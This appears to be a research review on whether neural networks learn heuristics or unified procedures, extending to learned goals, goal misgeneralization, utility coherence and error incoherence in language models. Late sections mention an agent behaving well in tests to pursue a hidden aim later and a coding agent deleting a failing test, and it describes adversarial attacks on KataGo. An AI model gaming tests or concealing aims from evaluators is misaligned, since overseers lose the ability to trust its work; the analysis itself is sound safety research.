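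For each pair, the researchers identified the shortest phrase that contained the difference and the words needed to judge it, then checked whether that phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. Small language models with 35 to 130 million weights generally reached 80% accuracy sooner on pairs whose phrases had appeared. In the 60-million-weight model, the delay on the other pairs was statistically significant in at least two of three training runs for five of the six kinds of grammar that met the researchers' criteria.

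To see whether the delay could be due to chance, the researchers compared it with delays between random groups of the same sizes. But this comparison doesn't control for word frequency. Phrases found in the training text may contain more common words, which a model would learn sooner anyway. The experiment is also weak evidence for an algorithm, because a model could improve on unseen phrases by learning broader heuristics. After the delay, attention from the word being tested to the word that determined its form was concentrated in a few heads. This could be the start of a shared mechanism, but the researchers did not test whether it handles every case.

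### Simple solutions and good ones

Many researchers expect networks to generalize because of simplicity bias, a tendency toward simple functions. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), networks have this bias even before training, and much research links it to good generalization. If an algorithm is the shortest way to describe a task, we might expect the bias to favour it.

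But the effect of a preference for simplicity depends on what counts as simple. Each rule in a bag of heuristics is simple, so a preference for simple parts would lead to heuristics. The bag as a whole has a long description, so a preference for a short overall description would lead to an algorithm instead.

Even a bias towards simple overall functions only helps if the task has a simple solution. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that the data must be simple in the same sense as the functions the network favours, and that the bias would probably make predictions worse on more random data.

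A network can also prefer a simple rule to an exact one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes data with two classes and several features. A single threshold on one feature separated the classes with some errors. Any one of the other features was enough to classify every example correctly, but the classes alternated across seven bands of its values. The networks used only the single-threshold feature. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, 50%, while scrambling all the others had no effect.

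These networks scored about 94–95% on new examples, although an exact rule would have scored 100%, and an extensive search for better training settings didn't help. They scored 98–99.9% on the training examples, apparently because they had memorized many of the exceptions to their heuristic. Together, the heuristic and the memorized exceptions fitted the training data almost as well as the exact rule would have.

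More training can strengthen a network's bias towards simple features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied networks with small starting weights. They proved that early in training, the features a network learns cluster around a few directions, however wide the network is. On data resembling the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, the bias towards simple features grew stronger later in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to unfamiliar data, and their experiments on images support this. In grokking, by contrast, the later network generalises better, so longer training does not consistently make a solution more or less general.

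Simplicity is still a reasonable guide on average. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tested alternatives to the usual bias toward simple solutions by letting networks learn new activation functions, which determine how a neuron responds to its input. On tasks where that bias was unhelpful, the new functions improved generalization by allowing more complex solutions. Sorting is another exception, because the two-stage solution worked better on longer lists.

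### Whether everything is a heuristic

Some people make the stronger claim that heuristics are the basic unit of all computation in neural networks. They use "heuristic" to mean any simple, local function learned from data, such as a logical test, a small piece of arithmetic or the retrieval of a fact. Each layer applies many of these functions, and later layers build on the results. In their view, a network generalizes by combining familiar heuristics in new ways, and becomes more capable by learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them. They accept that a network can search or plan, but think it uses heuristics to do so.

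This view is plausible because one layer of a transformer can do only a limited amount of work, so anything complicated must be made of simpler steps. It also gives researchers a practical goal, since they could explain one of a network's answers by finding the heuristics behind it, without cataloguing everything the network represents.

However, if any simple function counts as a heuristic, then every computation is a bag of heuristics. For example, a network might decode a cipher by moving each letter one place along the alphabet, as many times as necessary. A supporter of the strong position could call the one-place move a heuristic, and an opponent could call its repetition an algorithm, even though they agree about everything the network does.

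This objection doesn't refute the position, but it means that no experiment could count against the position. It also removes the contrast between the bracket counter and the three rules that fail on `())(()`, even though we can use that contrast to predict which strings a network will get wrong.

A more limited version of the claim could be tested if its supporters specified, for example, that each heuristic depends on only a few others, or that a person can understand it without examining the rest of its layer. The Llama neuron for multiples of 13 seems to meet the second condition. The neurons in the modular addition network probably don't, because each one's activation varies periodically with the inputs, and its contribution to the answer makes sense only together with the other neurons at the same frequency.

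## Does scale turn heuristics into unified procedures?

If networks become more capable by learning more heuristics, the largest models should contain the most. But a long list of heuristics takes up many weights, and a unified procedure that solved the same problems might need fewer. Larger models might therefore replace their heuristics with more unified procedures.

Scale here can mean more weights, more training data, or more steps before the model answers. For each, the table lists signs that a network is consolidating its rules into a shared procedure and signs that it is only adding more rules.

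| What increases | Consolidation | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same parts handle more kinds of input | Each new part helps with a narrow class of inputs |
| Training data | Accuracy rises on many classes together, including some that training left out | The network learns one class at a time, common ones first |
| Steps before answering | The model repeats one step as often as the input requires | Extra steps help only up to a certain length or on familiar problems |

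A higher score is not enough to tell them apart, because a longer list also gives more right answers.

### A theory in which skills only add up

As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, but particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. To explain both, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. A quantum can be a fact, a skill or an algorithm. Well-trained models learn the most useful quanta first.

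The researchers assume that the share of predictions that need quantum number k is proportional to

1 / k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. In the simplest version, each prediction needs only one quantum, and every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount where it applies. After a model has learned the first n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss comes from predictions that need a later one. Adding up their shares gives

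avoidable loss ∝ 1 / n^α

If every quantum uses the same number of weights, n is proportional to model size, so the avoidable loss falls as the same power of model size. The model also needs some minimum number of examples to learn each quantum. As the training set grows, examples of rare quanta accumulate slowly, so the avoidable loss falls only as 1/D^(α/(α+1)) for D training examples.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 invented tasks whose frequencies followed the power law. In each task, a network had to find the parity of three particular bits out of 100, and an extra part of the input identified the task. As the researchers widened the networks or added data, the average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each task dropped suddenly, generally earlier for more frequent tasks.

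Accumulating skills can therefore produce smooth improvement. But these networks had only one hidden layer, which gave them little opportunity to do anything else. Sharing a parity computation among all 500 tasks would take two stages, one to select the three relevant bits and another to find their parity.

The evidence from language models is less clear. Across six sizes of Pythia, average loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, although a seventh, larger model didn't fit the trend. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but more often it fell gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting the tokens that improve gradually uses several quanta, but a single mechanism that became more precise would also produce gradual improvement. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well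 but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

The theory also doesn't include a way for new quanta to replace old ones. If a model learned twenty special cases of carrying and then the general rule, it would have learned 21 quanta under the theory, which doesn't specify whether the first twenty disappear.

### When a list is cheaper than a procedure

The opposing argument is that a long enough list of heuristics becomes less efficient than a general procedure, as memorization does in grokking. Michaud and colleagues themselves note that memorizing sums is highly inefficient when the numbers are large.

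Whether a network ever needs such a long list depends on how quickly the list covers the task. The table compares three cases: the long Collatz step, with one rule for each pair of loop lengths; the simplest version of the quantization model, with Pythia's exponent; and addition modulo 113, with one rule for each pair of numbers.

| Rules learned, most common first | Collatz inputs missed | Predictions missed under the power law | Modular sums missed |
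|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31% | 82% | 99.95% |
| 28 | 3.5% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 66 | 0.3% | 67% | 99.5% |
| 190 | 0.002% | 62% | 98.5% |

With 190 rules, a Collatz network would miss about one input in 50,000. Learning a general loop would barely reduce its loss, so there is little training pressure to replace the rules. In modular addition, 190 rules cover only 1.5% of the pairs, and a single method for all pairs takes much less network capacity than a separate rule for each.

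Under the power law, even a million quanta would leave about 30% of predictions uncovered. A procedure that handled many rare cases at once would therefore be valuable, but only if those cases shared a rule. The same table of digits and carries works for every long sum, but knowing the capital of France doesn't help with the capital of Peru. The network must also have enough layers to run the procedure.

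This suggests that adding weights can favor a list of heuristics, while adding data can favor a single general procedure. A larger network has room for a longer list, so a compact procedure is less necessary. More data can include more rare cases, and a list must grow to cover them. Small networks have shown both effects. Widening the sorting networks made the solution that fails on close numbers more common, and networks that had learned modular addition kept the general algorithm only if they continued to train on enough pairs.

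### Comparing models of different sizes

Few studies compare how models of different sizes solve the same task, and most of those studies use models with at most about 12 billion weights.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features represented smallness and the request for an opposite in all three languages, while other features represented the language of the answer. The researchers then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features found using an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the new features had to be six times as strong as in the English prompt.

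To see how common such sharing is, the researchers compared the features active in paragraphs on many topics with those active in their translations. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

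This is evidence of reuse across contexts, but it comes from one pair of models. The comparison also measures shared concepts rather than shared procedures. A model could have one feature for "small" and still use separate rules for it in each language. The synonym experiment is better evidence of a shared operation, but it does not show that larger models share the operation more widely.

A model can also have both a general method and a shortcut for the same question. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first identified Texas and then Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. The researchers also found a shortcut, a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

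Naganna and colleagues compare three Llama models on arithmetic. The table shows, among the neurons that matter in symbols, word problems and code, the share of labelled ones with exactly the same set of rule families in all three formats.

| Operation | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 36.0% | 44.3% | 53.9% |
| Subtraction | 7.9% | 14.5% | 23.5% |
| Multiplication | 16.7% | 15.2% | 20.1% |
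| Division | 6.0% | 18.5% | 24.8% |

The larger models mostly use their neurons more consistently, but the neurons still fit descriptions such as ranges and digit patterns. The heuristics therefore seem to be better organised rather than replaced. Llama3-70B also seems to rely on neurons that fit these descriptions.

Part of the trend may come from which layers the neurons are in. In the smallest model, a probe can reliably read the answer only from the second-to-last layer onwards, while the largest model has twelve more layers after the answer becomes readable. Neurons in those extra layers may be passing on a finished answer, which would look similar in every format.

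Results for other tasks are mixed. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed attention heads one at a time and counted how many removals it took to do 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task. If a unified mechanism became more compact with size, larger models should need fewer removals. In Pythia, it took 22 removals to do this much damage to continuing a repeated sequence at 1.4 billion weights, and 28 at 6.9 billion. For recalling facts, it took 135, 50 and 93 at three increasing sizes. In Qwen2.5, it took between two and six for the repeated-sequence task, and one for recalling facts at every size.

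Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to Qwen's attention design, in which several heads share part of their computation, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and tokenizers. The low counts are also hard to interpret. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for recalling facts was in the first layer, so removing it may have spoiled the input to every later layer, in which case the result would not show that one head recalls facts.

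Using one mechanism for several related tasks doesn't always require a large model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studied sentences in which a word such as "what" is separated from its verb, as in "I know what she bought". At every size tested in the Pythia and Gemma 3 families, one localised mechanism handled several constructions of this kind. The results for Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights were similar.

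But a model can use different parts for different versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit for one variant often failed on another. So when a model reuses the same parts for two formats, that is weak evidence that it has one procedure for the whole task.

None of these comparisons showed a bag of heuristics in a small model and a unified procedure for the same task in a larger one. They can't rule out such a change in the largest current models, whose mechanisms outside researchers can rarely examine.

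### Superhuman Go and the ring of stones

Go can be used to test the effect of extreme competence, though not of model size. Two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network that judges positions with a search through possible future moves. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

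*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo. The opponent lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial Policies in Go*, the opponent won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. The opponent could still win when KataGo used ten million visits. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The trained opponent otherwise loses to amateurs.

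KataGo's developer suggested that the network judged a group's safety by a local method that failed on larger groups. The network's convolutional design, which builds up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, could explain this. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the idea in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a program based on a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. They also tested two defences that added examples of the attack to KataGo's training. The first started some training games from positions that people had constructed, and the second trained KataGo and its attacker against each other for nine rounds.

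The table shows how often the ring attack worked against each program. The attackers used against the defended programs had been trained further to find new weaknesses.

| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on constructed positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Trained for nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

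The defences made attacks harder, and the program from the ninth round could beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train that program, won 81% of games when the program searched with 512 visits. Extra search also helped, reducing the attacker's win rate to 4% at 4,096 visits. The transformer lost to attackers too, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness.

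KataGo's developer offered another explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. The program learns by playing against itself, and rings rarely arise in those games. They also come in very many variants, depending on the size of the ring, the safety of the group inside and the empty points around each group. Skill at ordinary capturing contests doesn't carry over well enough to them. This fits accumulation, because training fixed KataGo's play on the variants it covered but didn't produce a method for the rest. People handle the variants easily, so a more general method exists.

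Tseng and colleagues found another weakness that didn't involve rings. KataGo would give away two stones, apparently predicting that it could recapture one, when the recapture was forbidden by the superko rule, which prevents players from repeating an earlier position. KataGo's developer found that the network made the same predictions in these positions whichever version of the rule was in force. The version almost never affects the best move, so ignoring it is an excellent heuristic in ordinary games.

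These findings come mainly from how the programs play and don't reveal the full mechanism behind either mistake. In September 2026, the KataGo project reported that its main training run was using transformer models. Researchers do not appear to have published a test of the ring attack on these models.

### Running a procedure outside the network

Search gives a Go program more steps, but it still depends on the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches. A language model can instead use extra steps to follow an exact procedure. The model produces each token in a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. Later passes can read that token, so a model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens can use up to 3,200 layers in sequence.

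For a long sum, the model can write the result and carry for each column, starting on the right. It could handle each column with a memorized table of digits and carries, or with heuristics that happened to cover every combination. If it also picked out the right digits for each column, the written procedure would be exact for numbers of any length that fit in the model's input, even though the network had no general method for adding long numbers in one pass.

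The risk of a mistake also grows with each written step, just as it grows with the number of close carries in a long sum. Checking the work can help if it catches the mistake.

The model must also keep following the procedure. *AlgBench* (2026) tested reasoning models on 3,000 original algorithm problems. Some models reached correct intermediate states, then switched from a valid strategy to a wrong one. Larger models did better on some kinds of algorithm, but gained little on problems that required optimising a whole solution. Newer models may do better on these problems, but the network still has to choose each step.

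Running code removes most of these steps from the network. This can make the whole system far more reliable, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python scripts, even if the network is no better at addition.

Writing out steps or calling a program doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has the same internal mechanisms when it later has to answer in one pass. A perfect score with code is therefore no evidence that the network contains a general procedure for addition. Bie and colleagues doubt that scale alone will solve long addition.

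Training on written steps, by contrast, changes the weights. This is how Bai and colleagues' small networks learned to multiply without writing out their working. Training language models to reason in writing could also change how they answer without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after that training, on long sums that it must answer in a single pass per token.

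## What competence built from heuristics implies about learned goals

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in a network led to rewarded actions. This shapes the network's skills and its motives, meaning whatever makes it favour some outcomes over others. If training builds skills out of rules that apply only in certain contexts, it may build motives the same way, and a trained agent may have no single goal.

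The premise that skills are built from heuristics holds for many of the networks studied, but not for those that learned exact procedures for modular addition or carrying. The inference from skills to motives is weaker. A network may need many rules to subtract, but a goal such as "reach the coin" may need only one internal signal that all its skills can use. A person who plays chess by hundreds of rules of thumb still plays to win. An agent whose skills are heuristic could therefore have one aim or several.

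### One objective or many influences

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how training could produce a single goal. The paper calls a system an optimizer if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone don't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it was the inventor who searched for a good design.

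Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If it finds a network that runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Developers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which only has to give good results in training. For example, an agent might be trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

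Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that every network is like this. They point out that plants run on heuristics that evolution selected, while humans also plan. They acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce a coherent objective, and that this assumption needs further study.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a different picture in a 2022 essay, *The shard theory of human values*. They describe human values as "sets of contextually activated heuristics" (quoted in *shard theory is it true for humans*). A baby who enjoys juice learns to grab the pouch, then to move towards it, and then to work out where it might be. These learned influences form a "shard" that becomes active when juice is relevant and makes the baby more likely to choose plans that lead to juice. Other shards favour other plans, and a person's behaviour depends on which shards are active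 and how strong they are.

The theory might apply to AI because developers often train AI with reinforcement learning, and people seem to learn in a similar way. This similarity is a reason to take the theory seriously, but it is weak evidence that the theory is true of AI, especially since Hubinger and colleagues also use humans as their example of a learned optimizer.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), contrasted ruthless pursuit of one coherent objective with a mishmash of desires that depend on context. Both pictures could be partly right if an agent searched well for plans but scored them differently in different contexts. Researchers could in principle tell these cases apart by intervening on the agent. Editing a single objective should redirect the agent everywhere, while editing one context-dependent desire, or shard, should change its behaviour only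 where that shard is active.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

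An agent can collect a coin by accident if the coin lies on its path, so its success rate can overstate how well it learned the intended goal. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities but appears to pursue the wrong objective. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it optimizes some reward and one in which it is a "device" that follows a fixed policy without optimizing anything. A failure qualifies if the agent gets little of the intended reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation. They calculated these probabilities only for a small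 grid world, so they haven't shown which explanation is better for CoinRun.

"Heuristic" seems the better description there. Further tests suggested that the agent had learned to move right, not to seek the wall at the end. An agent can follow a rule such as "go right and avoid obstacles" without representing a destination.

The case for a goal is stronger in another of their experiments, where an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Mazes of this type have only one route between any two points, so the agent must sometimes move away from the corner to reach it. An agent that only moved up and right would get stuck in dead ends. However, the agent could have succeeded either by searching for a route or by recognising useful patterns in the walls.

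A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. It continued to collect keys when doing so no longer helped, as one would expect if training had built a separate motive for each useful step.

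Some evidence also suggests that the CoinRun agent learned more than one proxy. It had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which predicted future rewards to help train the actor. The actor learned to go in a direction, while the critic learned to value a location. This shows that the same training can produce different proxies in different parts of a system. It doesn't show that conflicting motives affected the agent's behaviour, because only the actor chose the moves.

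Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But the maze agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area near it during training. An agent can therefore keep relying on a proxy even when some training examples contradict it.

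### Preferences that lose money

The coherence argument gives a reason to expect more capable agents to have a single goal. Suppose an agent chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, and will pay a penny to swap its drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, a trader can offer it these swaps:

| Swap | Total paid |
|---|---|
| Tea for juice | 1p |
| Juice for coffee | 2p |
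| Coffee for tea | 3p |

The agent has its tea back but is 3p poorer, and the trader can start again. No set of scores fits these preferences, because tea would have to score higher than coffee, coffee higher than juice, and juice higher than tea. If an agent can compare every pair of outcomes and its preferences have no such cycles, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always chooses the outcome with the higher number. According to the coherence argument, training and competition remove wasteful behaviour, so capable agents should end up acting as if they maximised one utility function.

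One reply is that training corrects only the inconsistencies that arise in it. If the agent loses 3p to the cycle in one out of every 100,000 training episodes, removing the cycle would save an average of 0.00003p per episode, so there is little pressure to remove it, as with the rare long loops in the Collatz task. Training could also teach the agent not to pay for something it has just given up, which would stop its losses to this trader but leave all three preferences in place.

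A utility function can also fit an agent that has many motives. Choosing tea in the morning and coffee at night is consistent if the time counts as part of the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A utility function is evidence of a single goal only if it is fairly simple and predicts choices in new situations.

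### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 language models using descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and it had to answer "A" or "B". They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible with the formula

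P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% if every choice were a coin toss. The choices were highly consistent, but 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a 1% rate would mean about 200,000 cycles.

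Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The fitted preferences therefore have some influence on answers outside forced choices, or at least share a cause with them, but they leave many of those answers unexplained.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found similar consistency in seven newer models, where the fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting. But it also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites research that found only moderate consistency in the preferences models reveal through their choices.

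The format of the question matters too. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included that option.

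The neutral answers don't prove that the model is unbiased, since it may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer. Mazeika and colleagues say that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. But a ranking that disappears when the model can decline to choose is poor evidence of an aim it would pursue in every situation.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences extend to related cases. For each of 100 outcomes, they wrote a series of seven versions, from least to most desirable. For example, a series about a new medicine could run from relieving a mild illness to curing a fatal one. They compared each version with 30 unrelated outcomes, with 20 trials per pair. A series passed if the model chose each version at least as often as any worse version when both were compared with the same unrelated outcome.

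On average, only 59.5% of series passed, although the models chose the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly. The results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 don't show a steady improvement with size:

| Version | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

One changed answer in twenty trials can make a series fail the test, but a model that doesn't respond to the differences between versions can pass, because its choices never get worse. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of series with a reliable upward trend, 58%. Reasoning also reduced that share in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from models responding less to the differences.

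The pass rate with reasoning also varied by topic, averaging 89% for outcomes about life and species but only 39% for those about personal freedom. Context-bound motives would produce uneven results like these, but training on texts that disagree more about freedom than about saving species would too. Ajayi and colleagues suggest an explanation closer to the second.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

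An agent that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while an agent without a stable goal may fail differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by having the same model attempt each task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance measures how much its results differ from that average. Suppose an agent should stop at a coin but always stops three steps to the right. Its average squared error is 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it instead stops three steps to the left half the time and three steps to the right the other half, its average position is correct. Its average squared error is still 9, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

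The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. The models' errors were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer, and those questions also tended to be harder.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared among attempts at a single question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning had more incoherent errors, although they were about as accurate as shorter ones. But a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but one model. A model may reason for longer when an attempt is already going badly, in which case the length would be a sign of the problem, not its cause.

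As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even if larger models are less erratic overall. For example, if squared bias falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

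Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that capable AI systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Its experiments are good evidence that failures on long, hard tasks vary a lot, but they don't measure whether a model has one motive or many. Charton's network for greatest common divisors used a list of special cases, yet its errors were nearly all bias, because it gave almost the same wrong answer every time to the same kind of pair. A motive that always appears in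 one context and never in another would also count as bias, while an agent with a single goal could have high variance because it pursued that goal badly.

The tasks also had clear right answers that matched what the researchers wanted. If training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from the badly chosen objective would then come to dominate the error.

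### What fragmented motives would mean for safety

If an agent's motives depend on context, we have less reason to expect it to pursue one hidden aim everywhere. An agent that behaved well in tests so that it could pursue such an aim later would need a motive that stayed active during the tests and outweighed its others. This is less likely if each motive is active only in the situations that trained it.

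An agent can do harm without a single aim. For example, a coding agent that had learned to make software tests pass by any available means could delete a test that found a serious fault, even if it showed no similar tendency in other work.

Context-bound motives also make an agent harder to predict. A new situation could activate a combination of motives that never occurred together in training, so good behaviour in familiar tests would be weaker evidence about what the agent will do elsewhere. Repeating a task and combining the answers reduces variance, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed for o4-mini, but it leaves bias unchanged. Repetition is also often impractical for actions in the world, because an agent can't always undo an action and try again.

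Fragmented motives may not stay fragmented. In a short task, two conflicting motives may never be active together. In a project that lasts for weeks, a network acting on one motive may undo work it did while acting on another. This lowers the reward, so training favors changes that resolve the conflict. The result might be a shared objective or just another special rule, such as finishing one job before starting the next.

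Reflection could also make motives more consistent, since a model that writes out its reasons may notice that they conflict. Ajayi and colleagues' results offer some support for this, but reasoning seemed to help least on topics where the models were already most inconsistent. They suggest that reasoning brings out structure a model already has rather than creating new structure.

An agent could also act consistently without changing the motives in its weights. A network that adds unreliably in one pass can add long numbers by writing down each step, and an agent with many separate motives could write down one goal and check each action against it. This would be useful if the user supplied the goal, but dangerous if the goal came from a mistaken plan. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent the same conflicts between motives in short and long tasks, with and without a written plan,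 and comparing how consistent its choices are.
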